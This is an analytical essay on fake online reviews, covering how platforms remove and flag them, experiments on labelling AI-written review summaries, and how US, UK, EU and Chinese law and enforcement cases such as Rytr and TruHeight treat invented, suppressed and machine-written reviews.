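Platforms publish large removal figures, but these are hard to compare because each platform counts something different. *How Fake Review Alerts Help the Platform* (Watson, Matherly and Kirmani, 2026) reports that Yelp and Tripadvisor remove up to 9% of submissions in a typical year. Amazon (2024) counts the suspected fakes it blocked. *Trustpilot removes 7.8 million fake reviews* (NewsIreland.EU, 2026) gives the latest figures for Trustpilot.

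| Platform | Reviews removed or blocked | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon, 2023 | More than 250 million | Suspected fakes |
| Google, 2024 | More than 240 million | Reviews that broke any of its policies |
| Trustpilot, 2025 | 7.8 million, or 11% of submissions | Fakes |
| Yelp, 2025 | 11% of about 22 million submissions | Reviews that staff removed |
| Tripadvisor, typical year | Up to 9% of submissions | Fraudulent or unreliable reviews |

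Even one platform's removal figures are hard to interpret over time, because a rise can reflect more fraud, better detection or both. Trustpilot removed 4.5 million reviews in 2024, which 9colonne, an Italian news agency, puts at 7.4% of the 61 million posted that year. Removals rose by 73% in a year, while submissions rose by only 15%. Trustpilot warns that fraudsters are using AI to work on a larger scale, but TechInformed reports that the company also credited improved systems for a 53% increase in automatic removals between 2023 and 2024.

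The two explanations have opposite implications for readers. The table assumes that Trustpilot deleted no genuine reviews and caught 80% of fakes in 2025. The first row assumes it also caught 80% in 2024, and the second assumes it caught only 54% that year. The table's figures are shares of submitted reviews.

| Explanation | Fakes submitted, 2024 | Fakes submitted, 2025 | Fakes left online, 2024 | Fakes left online, 2025 |
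|---|---|---|---|---|
| More fraud, same detection | 9.25% | 13.75% | 1.85% | 2.75% |
| Same fraud, better detection | 13.75% | 13.75% | 6.35% | 2.75% |

Both rows match the published removals exactly, but readers saw more fakes in one case and fewer than half as many in the other. The actual removals could also include genuine reviews deleted by mistake. Business Quarter's *AI discovery increases scrutiny of review integrity* (2026) reports that software made 91% of the removals and more than 200 specialists handled complex cases. If Trustpilot wrongly deleted 2% of genuine reviews, more than a million of the 7.8 million reviews it removed were genuine.

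The share of reviews that a platform filters out may be a poor measure of fraud. *Fake It Till You Make It* (Luca and Zervas, 2016) found that Yelp filtered out roughly 16% of restaurant reviews. In 2025, after language models had made fake reviews far cheaper to produce, Yelp's software declined to recommend 17% of all reviews. The two figures cover different businesses, but their similarity suggests that the share depends heavily on how strict Yelp chooses to be.

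Watson and colleagues cite a 2023 Tripadvisor report for the claim that platforms can stop about 75% of fake reviews before anyone reads them. A platform can calculate such a rate only from the fakes it eventually found, so the true rate is lower if some were never found.

Outsiders sometimes find obvious fakes that a platform missed. The British consumer group Which? reported on a business that had 4.9 stars on Trustpilot from 974 reviews, although its page carried a Trustpilot alert for misleading behavior. People who had reviewed no other business left 91% of its five-star ratings. One-time reviewers aren't necessarily fake, since they wrote 23% of the Tripadvisor reviews in Mayzlin and colleagues' data, but 91% is hard to explain innocently. Trustpilot said it had removed suspected fakes from the businesses Which? investigated.

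The strongest evidence that deletion works comes from He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio's study of Amazon. Sellers who bought reviews around the time when Amazon temporarily deleted many more of them gained much less. Deletion also raises the cost of each fake that survives. If a platform deletes 80% of fakes, a seller needs to buy five for every one that stays up, which costs $150 if the seller refunds a $30 kettle each time. Someone who posts machine-written reviews from free accounts on an open site still pays almost nothing, so deletion works best combined with verification.

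Amazon and Google have also sued people who sell fake reviews, including, in October 2024, the operators of Bigboostup.com. These lawsuits may have closed individual businesses but have not ended the trade. Two years later, Osborne found black markets for Amazon and Google reviews operating "in plain sight", often through Facebook.

### Warning readers about a business

Platforms usually delete fake reviews without announcing it. Yelp also posts alerts about businesses, and in 2023 it published a list of every business that had received one. Watson and colleagues used the list to compare 4,963 of these businesses with about 150,000 others on Yelp. They tracked the star ratings in new reviews from five years before each alert to three years after it.

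Before the alerts, new ratings of these businesses rose further and further above the level expected from the comparison group. The excess peaked at 0.32 stars two quarters before the alert and disappeared in the quarter when the alert went up. No clear excess returned over the next three years, even long after the alert had come down.

The drop after Yelp's alerts is encouraging, but Yelp did not choose the businesses at random, and the researchers don't know what criteria it used. Yelp also removes the fake reviews from a business's score when it issues an alert. The drop is too abrupt to be a coincidence, but it could have come from the public warning, the removals or closer monitoring of businesses that Yelp had already caught. In a fair test, Yelp would delete the fake reviews of every business it caught and show the alert for a random half.

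The recovery was also less complete for some businesses. Yelp issues one kind of alert for offering rewards for reviews and another for suspicious patterns, such as many positive reviews from the same internet address. Among businesses that received the second kind, new ratings were about 0.1 stars too high again by the end of the three years, possibly because some had resumed cheating. That was roughly a third of the peak excess.

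The alerts also came late, as the businesses' ratings were already unusually high almost four years earlier. Reviews posted in the meantime, including genuine ones, collected more than 500,000 "useful" votes from other users.

In an experiment by the same researchers, 303 people saw a Yelp page for a café with ten reviews averaging 3.9 stars. Half of them first saw an alert that the café had offered payment for reviews. The alert made people less willing to choose the café (4.26 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.84 without the alert) but improved their opinion of Yelp's integrity (5.17, compared with 4.48). Of those who saw the alert, 65% read any of the café's reviews, compared with 78% of those who did not.

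*Red Flag! The Consequences of Alerting Consumer to Fake Reviews* argues that people who see an alert about fake reviews correct too much, which can create the bias the alert is meant to remove. On Yelp, the score under an alert already excludes the fakes that Yelp found. If a café's fakes added 0.3 stars and Yelp has removed them all, a reader who subtracts another 0.3 underrates the food. Some readers may reasonably want to avoid a dishonest business even if its food is good. The alert would be clearer if it included the number of reviews Yelp removed and a note that the current score excludes them.

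Trustpilot also uses warnings. It had 10,338 active ones in 2025, up 20% on the year before, though this figure also measures only activity. The business that Which? found with 4.9 stars had a warning on its page, but its score still included suspicious praise.

Watson and colleagues think alerts benefit the platform, partly because people who reviewed a business with an alert went on to write better reviews of other businesses. But a platform's reputation is a poor measure of success. Penn State describes research on five practices that review sites can use against fake reviews, and it focused on whether they increase consumers' trust. Higher trust helps shoppers only if the reviews deserve it, so a site that displayed reassuring badges without catching more fakes would gain trust and leave its users worse off.

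### Labeling machine-written text

Labels are meant to tell readers when a judgment comes from a machine. Some laws now require them for certain AI content, but experiments outside shopping give little reason to expect labels alone to make readers more discerning. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with 1,601 Americans in which labels did not make messages less persuasive. In another experiment, reported by The Debrief, more than 400 people judged social media posts about science, and labeling posts as AI-generated made false ones seem more credible and true ones less credible.

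The largest test with reviews took place on a car marketplace in Asia. Choi, Ghose and colleagues, in *When AI Disclosure Backfires*, randomly divided 152,634 users into seven groups between November 2024 and August 2025. One group saw no review summary. The others saw either a balanced summary, with strengths and weaknesses, or a positive-only one. Each kind was unlabeled, labeled "Human Editor-Generated" or labeled "AI-Generated". One balanced summary praised a car's spacious interior and comfortable ride, and warned that it was expensive to buy and maintain and hard to park in cities.

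The researchers recorded whether users asked for a dealer appointment and whether they bought the car. Each group had between 21,000 and 23,000 users. In the appointment rate, each car a user viewed counts separately.

| Summary | Label | Appointments per 1,000 cars viewed | Purchases |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 24.9 | 60 |
| Balanced | None | 25.1 | 70 |
| Balanced | Human editor | 24.1 | 97 |
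| Balanced | AI | 29.7 | 38 |
| Positive-only | None | 27.0 | 85 |
| Positive-only | Human editor | 27.0 | 110 |
| Positive-only | AI | 24.7 | 87 |

On balanced summaries, the AI label raised the appointment rate by 18% but cut purchases by nearly half. Choi and colleagues suggest that people assume an AI has systematically processed a large number of reviews, so they take both its praise and its criticism more seriously. The praise would make a car seem worth a visit to the dealer, but the criticism would matter more when buyers are about to spend around $62,000, the average price on the site. Both effects were stronger for cars with more reviews, which fits this explanation.

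On positive-only summaries, the AI label lowered the appointment rate but barely changed purchases (87 compared with 85). The researchers call the pattern for balanced summaries an "AI disclosure paradox". Holtz (2026) responded to the study at the conference where it was presented, in *Generative AI as a market intermediary*. Holtz doubts that the pattern is general, because it appears in only a couple of the groups, and warns that comparing so many groups makes chance findings more likely.

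Each group made only 38 to 110 purchases. The researchers compared five versions with the unlabeled balanced summary on two outcomes. After a strict correction for these ten comparisons, the AI label's two effects on balanced summaries remain statistically significant, but the gains in purchases from the two human-editor versions do not. Combining balanced and positive-only summaries gives stronger evidence for the human label's effect on purchases than for the AI label's. Human-labeled summaries led to 207 purchases and unlabeled ones to 155, a gap that chance would produce less than once in 100 times. AI-labeled summaries led to 125 purchases, and chance would produce a gap that large from the unlabeled ones about once in 20 times. These results come from conference slides, and a full analysis could change them, for example by accounting for the possibility that purchases of the same car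 model may be related, as Holtz suggests.

It is also unclear from Choi and colleagues' slides who wrote the summaries labeled "Human Editor-Generated". Holtz describes the AI-labeled and unlabeled balanced summaries as identical. If the human-labeled ones used the same text, at least one of the two labels was false. If the false label was the human one, the experiment measured how much a company gains by passing off machine judgment as a person's. The apparent gain, about a third more purchases than with no label, would help explain why companies may be reluctant to label AI text voluntarily.

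Whether the AI label "backfired" depends on whose interests count. The balanced summary drew 32 fewer purchases with the label than without it. Those purchases would be worth about $2 million at the average price, so the marketplace has reason to dislike the label. But a lost sale can leave a buyer better off, if they learned in time that the car would not fit their parking space, or worse off, if they rejected a suitable car because an AI had mentioned its weaknesses. Purchase counts cannot distinguish these cases. Judged by sales alone, the best summary in the experiment would be the one that left out every weakness and was credited to a human editor.

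To test readers' accuracy, researchers could ask people who had read a summary what share of reviewers complained about parking, and compare their answers with the reviews. They could also ask car buyers six months later whether the car had the problems they expected. A label that made readers more accurate would be worth having even if it reduced sales.

Labels also can't correct a summary that misrepresents the reviews. Holtz discusses Quan and Shen's *Soft Deception by Design*, which found that AI summaries for 905 Tripadvisor hotels were more positive than the reviews they summarized. A reader who sees "AI-generated" learns that a machine wrote the summary, but not whether it is too positive or too negative. A note such as "Based on 65 reviews, nine of which mention noise" would be more informative.

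### Letting software write and people judge

Community Notes, a feature of the social network X, lets volunteers write short notes that add context to misleading posts. Other volunteers rate whether each note is helpful, and X shows a note to everyone only if raters who usually disagree with each other find it helpful. X began testing the system in 2021, when it was still called Twitter, and has published the code.

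The core of the algorithm predicts each rating from four numbers:

rating = μ + iᵤ + iₙ + fᵤfₙ

Here μ is the average rating, iᵤ is how generous rater u is, and iₙ is how helpful note n is to people in general. The numbers fᵤ and fₙ represent the viewpoints of the rater and the note, which the algorithm infers from who agreed with whom on past notes. If a note is popular with only one side, the product fᵤfₙ accounts for its ratings and iₙ stays low. In the basic version of the algorithm, X shows a note if iₙ reaches about 0.4.

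Suppose 80 raters belong to one camp and 20 to another. In the first camp, 90% find note A helpful, but only 10% of the second camp do. In both camps, 70% find note B helpful. A simple vote favors A, by 74% to 70%. With both camps weighted equally and the generosity terms left out, A's general helpfulness is 50%, halfway between 90% and 10%, while B's is 70%, so the rule favors B. An operator with a hundred like-minded accounts also gains little, because they count as more support from the same side.

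In July 2025 X began a pilot allowing software to write notes too. These notes are labeled as AI-written and, like any other note, need approval from human raters with different viewpoints. This is almost the reverse of laundering, since readers know that a machine wrote the text and people approved it.

Published notes seem to reduce engagement with the posts they are attached to. Slaughter and colleagues (2025) estimated that posts received about 46% fewer reposts and 44% fewer likes after a note appeared than they otherwise would have. These figures do not show whether readers ended up with more accurate beliefs. The main criticism is that few notes are published. The Digital Democracy Institute of the Americas reported in 2025 that more than 90% of notes never reached the public. AI writers can produce notes faster, but they also give the volunteers more to rate. People can also approve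 a fluent note that is wrong, particularly if they check it with a chatbot that makes the same mistake.

A review site could adapt the idea for AI summaries. Software would draft the sentences, and verified customers would judge whether each one fairly describes the product. The site would show only sentences that satisfied and dissatisfied customers both accept. In a kettle's summary, "boils quickly" would probably pass, but "customers love the lid" would fail if the lid had broken for a fifth of them.

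The rule would work badly for rare but serious complaints. Most guests at the Turkish hotel that Which? investigated would not have witnessed the harassment that others described, so they might reject a sentence about it. A site would need to handle safety complaints separately. The rule also wouldn't suit matters of taste, where shoppers want to know about the disagreement.

### How the measures compare

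| Measure | Evidence | Effect | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase verification | Comparison of 2,931 hotels on two sites by Mayzlin and colleagues | Fewer fake reviews, but far fewer reviews overall | Buyers can post a machine's opinion |
| Proof of personhood | Design proposals | Should make invented reviewers more expensive | No measured effect on reviews |
| Deletion | Amazon's temporary purge | Sellers gained much less from fakes | Removal counts don't show how many fakes remain |
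| Warning notices | 4,963 businesses and an experiment by Watson and colleagues | Inflated ratings ended, and readers avoided the business | Yelp did not assign alerts at random |
| AI labels on summaries | Field experiment by Choi and colleagues | More appointments and fewer purchases, for balanced summaries only | Nobody measured whether readers judged the cars better |
| Approval across viewpoints | Community Notes on X | Posts with notes spread less | Few notes appear, and reviews are a different task |

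## What the law requires and how it has been enforced

Misleading customers was illegal long before chatbots could write reviews. Newer laws name specific practices and make them easier to punish. Most of these laws apply to businesses rather than customers, and depend on whether a review misrepresents someone's experience. They are therefore stricter about invented customers than about misleading scores or real customers who post a chatbot's opinion.

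### Invented reviews

The main American law is the FTC's *Trade Regulation Rule on the Use of Consumer Reviews and Testimonials* (2024), usually called the Consumer Review Rule, which took effect on 21 October 2024. A business may not write, create or sell a review that materially misrepresents whether the reviewer exists, whether they used the product, or what their experience was. The rule also bans offering rewards for reviews on the condition that they are positive or negative, reviews by a company's managers that don't disclose their connection to it, and buying or selling fake followers.

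In a note to the rule, the FTC states that the rule covers AI-generated reviews and that the agency hopes it will deter them. The rule has no separate clause on AI, so a fake review written by AI is illegal for the same reason as one written by a person. An earlier draft covered any review by someone who "does not exist". The agency narrowed this to material misrepresentations, partly to avoid banning virtual influencers, the computer-generated characters that some brands use in advertising.

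Fake reviews already violated the FTC Act, so the rule mainly changed the remedies. After a Supreme Court decision in 2021, the agency generally had to win an administrative case before it could sue to recover customers' money. It can now sue directly in federal court over a violation of the rule, both to recover that money and to seek civil penalties.

The FTC must prove different things about a company's knowledge depending on what the company did. Suppose a kettle seller pays a marketing agency for 100 reviews, and the agency generates them with a chatbot. The agency created fake reviews, so it is liable whether or not it knew the rule. The seller is liable only if it knew or should have known that the reviews were fake. To obtain civil penalties from either company, the FTC must show that the company actually knew its conduct was deceptive and prohibited, or that this knowledge is "fairly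 implied" by the circumstances.

Several trade groups wanted buyers of reviews to be liable only if they had actual knowledge, while Consumer Reports wanted no knowledge requirement at all. Amazon suggested "knew or consciously avoided" for purchased reviews. The FTC kept "should have known". Its staff say that businesses have no general duty to investigate reviews, but must not ignore warning signs such as reviews that appear too soon after purchase, arrive in a sudden burst or describe the wrong product (FTC guidance). Someone using a language model can easily generate reviews that describe the right product, and can avoid the other two signs by waiting before posting and spacing the reviews out.

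By late December 2025, the FTC had alleged a violation of the rule in only one case, against the business-coaching company Growth Cave, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2025). The case was mostly about false promises of earnings, but it also concerned testimonials from people who had not disclosed that they worked for the company. One manager's settlement included a judgment of $48,597,538, the FTC reports, but that amount is a poor guide to the penalty for a misleading testimonial. The company and one of its chief executives agreed to the FTC's *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction, Monetary Judgment, and Other Relief* (2026) in January.

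On 22 December 2025, the FTC sent warning letters to ten companies it did not name. The template, *Warning Letter* (2025), gives the example of paying employees to get five-star reviews from friends and family and using reviews from people who had never tried the product. Recipients had five business days to describe how they would comply. The letter warned of penalties of up to $53,088 per violation, but it was not a formal finding that anyone had broken the rule.

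The next case, in April 2026, concerned TruHeight, which sold supplements that it said made children taller. According to the FTC's *TruHeight; Analysis of Proposed Consent Order to Aid Public Comment* (2026), employees had written some of its reviews, and real customers got refunds or 10% discounts for leaving five stars on sites such as Amazon. The FTC attributed several thousand five-star reviews to employees, according to Truth in Advertising, a consumer group. The final order imposes a $4 million judgment, but once the company and its two owners have paid $750,000, the rest is suspended because they could not afford more (FTC).

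TruHeight also bought more than 150 fake social media profiles, according to Truth in Advertising. Frankfurt Kurnit's *It's a Tall Tale* says bots used such profiles to post software-generated comments on the company's pages. Truth in Advertising has also attributed the reviews to "employees or AI chatbots", but the FTC attributes them to employees and vendors. The case is therefore clearer evidence of automated comments than of machine-written reviews.

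In May 2026 the federal government and Illinois sued Premium Home Service, a Chicago-area company accused of inventing thousands of local repair firms and their customers. The *Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Monetary Judgment, Civil Penalty Judgments, and Other Relief* (2026) describes one such firm, "Adani Electrical Services", which had 4.1 stars from 37 reviews and an address that belonged to a wine bar. Two of its five-star reviewers, "Rory Kendall" and "Betty Curtis", had photos taken from a professor and a former executive. Neither name was in the company's customer database. Some supposed customers had praised several firms in different parts of the country at about the same time.

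The complaint alleges that the scheme took tens of millions of dollars from well over 100,000 consumers, and it seeks civil penalties and redress. These are allegations, but they show how investigators can build a case without knowing who or what wrote a review. Customer records, stolen photos and implausible travel are better evidence of an invented reviewer than a detector's classification of the wording.

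Britain's Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 bans fake reviews and paid reviews that are not clearly marked. The bans took effect in April 2025. The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) can now decide without going to court whether a company has broken the law, and can fine it up to 10% of its global turnover. In two of the five cases it opened in March 2026, the CMA is investigating whether the funeral company Dignity asked staff to write positive reviews of its crematoria, and whether Pasta Evangelists offered customers undisclosed discounts for five-star ratings on delivery apps. Based on the turnover figures the CMA published, the maximum fines would be about £33 million for Dignity and £3.3 million for Pasta Evangelists.

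The British and American rules differ on what disclosure can excuse. The CMA's concern about Pasta Evangelists is that readers did not know about the discounts. Under the American rule, offering a discount only for five-star reviews is illegal even if every reviewer discloses the discount.

The British Act also requires sites that publish reviews to take reasonable and proportionate steps to prevent and remove fakes. The American rule exempts companies that merely host reviews, and the FTC rejected requests to add duties for review platforms, saying they were beyond the scope of its rulemaking. Before there were any decisions under the Act's bans, the CMA obtained formal commitments, called undertakings, from Google in January 2025 and from Amazon that June. Both companies agreed to improve how they detect and remove fake reviews and to punish repeat offenders. Google's sanctions include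 warnings on the profiles of British businesses that cheat. Amazon's undertakings also cover catalogue abuse, the reuse of one product's reviews for another. The FTC had planned to ban that practice specifically, but dropped the clause from its final rule.

The European Union's Directive 2019/2161, which has applied since May 2022, requires a trader that shows reviews to say whether and how it ensures that reviewers bought or used the product. A trader that does not check can comply by saying so. If it claims that reviewers are real customers, it must take reasonable and proportionate steps to verify this. The directive also bans submitting or commissioning false reviews.

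### Suppressed reviews

Deleting complaints can raise a score as effectively as inventing praise. In one investigation, the FTC learned that more than 4,500 merchants automatically published only four-star and five-star reviews. The FTC's rule bars a seller from presenting the reviews on its site as most or all of those submitted if it has withheld some because they were negative. The seller may remove abusive, irrelevant or clearly false reviews if it applies the same criteria to positive and negative ones. The rule also bans groundless legal threats against reviewers.

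This part of the rule covers reviews of products that the business itself sells, so it probably would not apply to a marketplace that only lists other companies' goods, although the general ban on deception still could. Britain's ban is broader. The CMA's Autotrader and Feefo case, which is about missing one-star reviews, involves such a marketplace. EU law bans misrepresenting reviews, and the directive's preamble gives the example of publishing positive reviews while deleting negative ones. China's E-Commerce Law forbids platforms to delete customers' reviews of goods sold there.

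A shop can also make complaints hard to find without deleting them. FTC staff say that sorting reviews by helpful votes does not count as suppression, and that the rule doesn't cover a page that puts all the five-star reviews first, but that making negative reviews hard to find could still violate the FTC Act. They say the rule also doesn't specifically ban a company from asking only its happy customers for reviews, though this could violate the Act too.

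### Misleading scores

The CMA is investigating whether the food-delivery company Just Eat's ratings system inflated the stars of certain restaurants and grocers. Such a system could produce misleading scores even if every review were genuine and published. The other four British investigations concern who wrote a review, what reward the reviewer got, or whether the site published it.

Suppose 100 customers rate a restaurant, and 60 of them give it five stars while 40 give it two. The plain mean is 3.8. If the app's formula starts every restaurant off with 100 imaginary five-star ratings, it displays 4.4 without any fake or deleted reviews. (This is an invented mechanism, not one the CMA has accused Just Eat of using.)

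The British Act can apply to such a score because it bans publishing "consumer review information" in a misleading way, and defines the term as information derived from or influenced by reviews. That wording also seems broad enough to cover an AI review summary. To apply it, the CMA has to decide what a score should be compared with. If it used the plain mean and treated every departure as misleading, it would prohibit Booking.com's practice of giving recent reviews extra weight, which may well help travelers. It would do better to ask whether the formula systematically favors praise, and whether customers would choose differently if they knew how it worked.

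American law has no equivalent. FTC staff say that a site that averages star ratings is still only hosting reviews under the rule. The agency can challenge a misleading score under the general ban on deception, as it did with Sitejabber. Its staff also warn that employees' reviews could break the law even if each one discloses that the reviewer works for the company, because shoppers who see only the raised average will miss the disclosures.

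The British cases have moved slowly. In October 2026, the CMA's head of consumer protection reported that all five review investigations were still open (Cochrane, 2026, *Direct consumer enforcement*). By then the agency had settled seven of the eight online pricing cases it had opened the previous November. Pricing cases may be quicker to settle partly because anyone can see a hidden fee by going through the checkout, whereas only the company's own records show how it calculated a score.

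### The Rytr case

The cases so far target businesses that used misleading reviews, but in September 2024 the FTC acted against Rytr, a company that made a tool for writing them. Rytr sold more than 40 AI writing functions for tasks such as emails, song lyrics and job descriptions. One, called "Testimonial & Review", turned a few words into a product review. Subscribers who paid $29 a month could generate as many reviews as they liked.

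The complaint was based on the tool's output, which often included "specific, often material details that have no relation to the user's input", as quoted in Inside Privacy's *FTC Sets Aside Rytr Final Order*. Nelson Mullins' *Rytr or Wrong* describes a prompt mentioning dog shampoo that produced a paragraph in which a satisfied owner said their dog smelled great, shed less and had a shinier coat. The FTC argued that Rytr had given its subscribers the means to deceive consumers, and that flooding the market with such reviews was unfair in itself. Rytr settled, and in December 2024 the commissioners voted 3–2 for a final order that banned it for 20 years from offering any service that generates reviews.

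Ferguson (2024), in *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, objected that the complaint did not identify any published Rytr review, let alone a false one. Rytr itself had made no misleading statement to consumers. Courts had held suppliers responsible for other companies' deception when the product was deceptive by nature, such as clothing falsely labeled as wool, or when the supplier had written the misleading sales material. They had also done so when a supplier knew, or had reason to know, that a customer would use the product to deceive. Ferguson argued that none of these applied to Rytr, and that the majority's reasoning would mean that companies selling pencils and word processors also break the law.

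The dissent compared the tool to the Betamax video recorder. People could use the Betamax to infringe copyright, but the Supreme Court declined to ban it in 1984 because it also had substantial lawful uses. Rytr's lawful use was helping a real customer write a first draft. MediaPost's *AI Company Rytr Enabled Users To Create Fake Reviews, FTC Charges* reports that Commissioner Melissa Holyoak, who also dissented, said the settlement went too far by banning every kind of review service.

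By December 2025 Ferguson was the FTC's chairman, and the White House had ordered the agency to review past settlements that might burden AI development. The two remaining commissioners voted to cancel the Rytr order. The FTC's *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order* largely adopts the dissent's reasoning. It points out that the complaint never alleged that Rytr knew of any illegal use, or that anyone had posted the many reviews some subscribers generated.

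The best argument for the original order is that Rytr's tool, unlike a pencil, made up details of the customer's experience. If a customer enters only "dog shampoo" and the draft says that the dog sheds less, the published review will contain an invented observation unless the customer corrects it. An honest customer also has no need for a thousand reviews. Because the text is very hard to trace once someone has copied it to another site, regulators may never be able to act if they must wait for a published fake that they can link to the tool.

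The best argument against the order is that it punished a company for unproven harm and would have prevented little of that harm. Any general-purpose chatbot could write the same paragraph about dog shampoo, so fraudsters could have switched products the same day. The ban would also have taken a drafting aid away from honest customers. Businesses that post fake reviews written with Rytr remain liable whether or not the tool is legal.

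The dissenters had the stronger legal argument, given how little the complaint contained about actual reviews. But they described customers as carefully correcting a first draft, and the available evidence does not support this well. The writers in Röttger and colleagues' experiment seldom edited the AI's version. A narrower order could have let Rytr keep its tool, provided the tool added no facts the user had not entered. Customers would still have had help with wording, but the software would have been barred from making up details such as the dog's shiny coat.

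### Undisclosed machine text

Neither the American rule nor the British bans require reviewers to disclose that a chatbot helped write a review. The EU and China have laws on labeling AI content, but these are not well suited to reviews.

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of text generators to mark the output as artificial in a machine-readable form. Tools that only assist with standard editing, or that do not substantially change what the user entered, are exempt. A spelling corrector would therefore be exempt, but a tool that turns a four-star rating into a paragraph probably would not be. The Act set 2 August 2026 as the article's start date, although in November 2025 the European Commission proposed more time for generators already on the market.

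The mark may not be detectable once the text is posted as a review. A mark stored in a file is lost when a customer copies the words into a form, and a statistical pattern in word choice is hard to detect in a text as short as most reviews. Article 50 also requires a visible notice on some AI text published to inform the public on matters of public interest, but a kettle review is unlikely to fall into that category. People who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes are also exempt from the notice requirement.

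A separate proposal, the Digital Fairness Act, is meant to update EU consumer law on matters such as manipulative website design and influencer marketing. In its work program, the Commission scheduled the proposal for the last quarter of 2026. It would still need approval from the European Parliament and the member states, so it imposes no duties on review sites yet.

China's labeling rules, in force since 1 September 2025, go further because they also require users who publish AI content on an online platform to declare it. The platform must look for a hidden mark in the file's metadata and label the content as AI-generated if it finds one. If there is no mark but the user has declared the content, the platform labels it as possibly AI-generated. If there is no mark or declaration but the platform detects signs of AI, it labels the content as suspected AI-generated.

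A pasted review usually has no metadata, so the label would depend on the customer's honesty or on a detector. Detectors have trouble with lightly edited text, so honest customers could be labeled "suspected" for fixing their grammar. Even a correct label may not help readers judge a product more accurately, and the car marketplace experiment did not measure whether it does.

### Whether the rules have reduced fakery

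No published study shows that any of these laws has reduced the number of fake reviews or led shoppers to choose better products. When the FTC issued its rule, it said it expected the main benefit to be deterrence. It also lacked good evidence on costs. A trade association ran two surveys of its members about the cost of complying and got 18 responses to one and 19 to the other, which the official in charge of the hearing considered too few to settle the matter.

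The most concrete result comes from Britain, where the CMA checked more than 100 review publishers and wrote to 54 of them about how to comply. It reports that 90% made changes, or about 49 firms, and that 75% said they understood the rules better. That is a good response, but a firm can change its policies without catching more fakes, and some would have updated them anyway once the new law took effect. The CMA could have learned more by writing to a random half of the firms first and comparing their reviews with those of the other half.

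The FTC says companies typically comply after a warning letter, according to Frankfurt Kurnit's *FTC Sends Warning Letters to Companies*. The FTC did not name the ten companies that received letters, so outsiders can't check whether their reviews changed.

The size of the penalties is also a poor guide to how much they deter. A seller who expects to earn $100 from a fake review should be deterred by a $53,088 penalty if the chance of paying it is more than about 1 in 530. But courts can set much lower amounts, and companies often can't pay. If TruHeight had 3,000 reviews by employees, its $750,000 payment came to at most $250 per review, since it also settled health claims. A $250 penalty would deter the same seller only if the chance of paying it were more than 40%. The black markets that Osborne found suggest that the trade has survived so far.

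Researchers could test the laws more directly by comparing Britain with Ireland. The same platforms serve both countries, but Britain's bans took effect in April 2025, while Irish law did not change that month. If signs of purchased reviews declined more among British businesses than among similar Irish ones, the bans would be a plausible cause. The comparison would work best for local services such as plumbers and restaurants, because online shops often show the same product reviews in both countries.

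### What the rules leave out

The table compares how the laws treat five practices. It leaves out general bans on misleading consumers unless they are the main tool available.

| Practice | United States | United Kingdom | European Union | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Business invents a customer | Banned | Banned | Banned | Banned |
| Seller hides negative reviews | Banned if it presents the rest as most or all | Banned | Banned | Platforms may not delete reviews |
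| Formula inflates a score based on genuine ratings | General ban on deception | Banned if misleading | Ban on misrepresenting reviews may apply | General ban on misleading publicity |
| Customer has a chatbot reword an honest opinion | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed, though the tool may have to mark the text | Allowed, but the customer must declare AI-generated text |
| Customer adopts a chatbot's opinion of a product they own | Allowed | No specific ban | No specific ban | Same duty to declare |

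The law treats the last two rows almost alike, although only the last involves borrowed judgment. Both customers have used the product, so both pass a legal test based on genuine experience. FTC staff say explicitly that the rule covers what happened when a person used a product, and does not apply to someone who claims to like it but doesn't. They also say ordinary consumers can't be liable under the rule for what they write.

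There are good reasons for this. A regulator can check whether someone bought a kettle, but has no practical way to check whether they really thought it deserved four stars. Few people would want an agency to try, or to fine a customer for accepting a suggestion. These laws also couldn't easily deal with a thousand honest customers who each lean slightly towards the same chatbot's view, because no single review would be false.

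Companies that supply drafting tools are a more realistic target. FTC staff already advise businesses not to provide the text of a testimonial, which is a form of advertising, without a reasonable basis for thinking it is true to the person's experience. Lawmakers could apply the same principle to software that drafts ordinary reviews. A company could show that it complied by keeping the customer's original star rating and notes.
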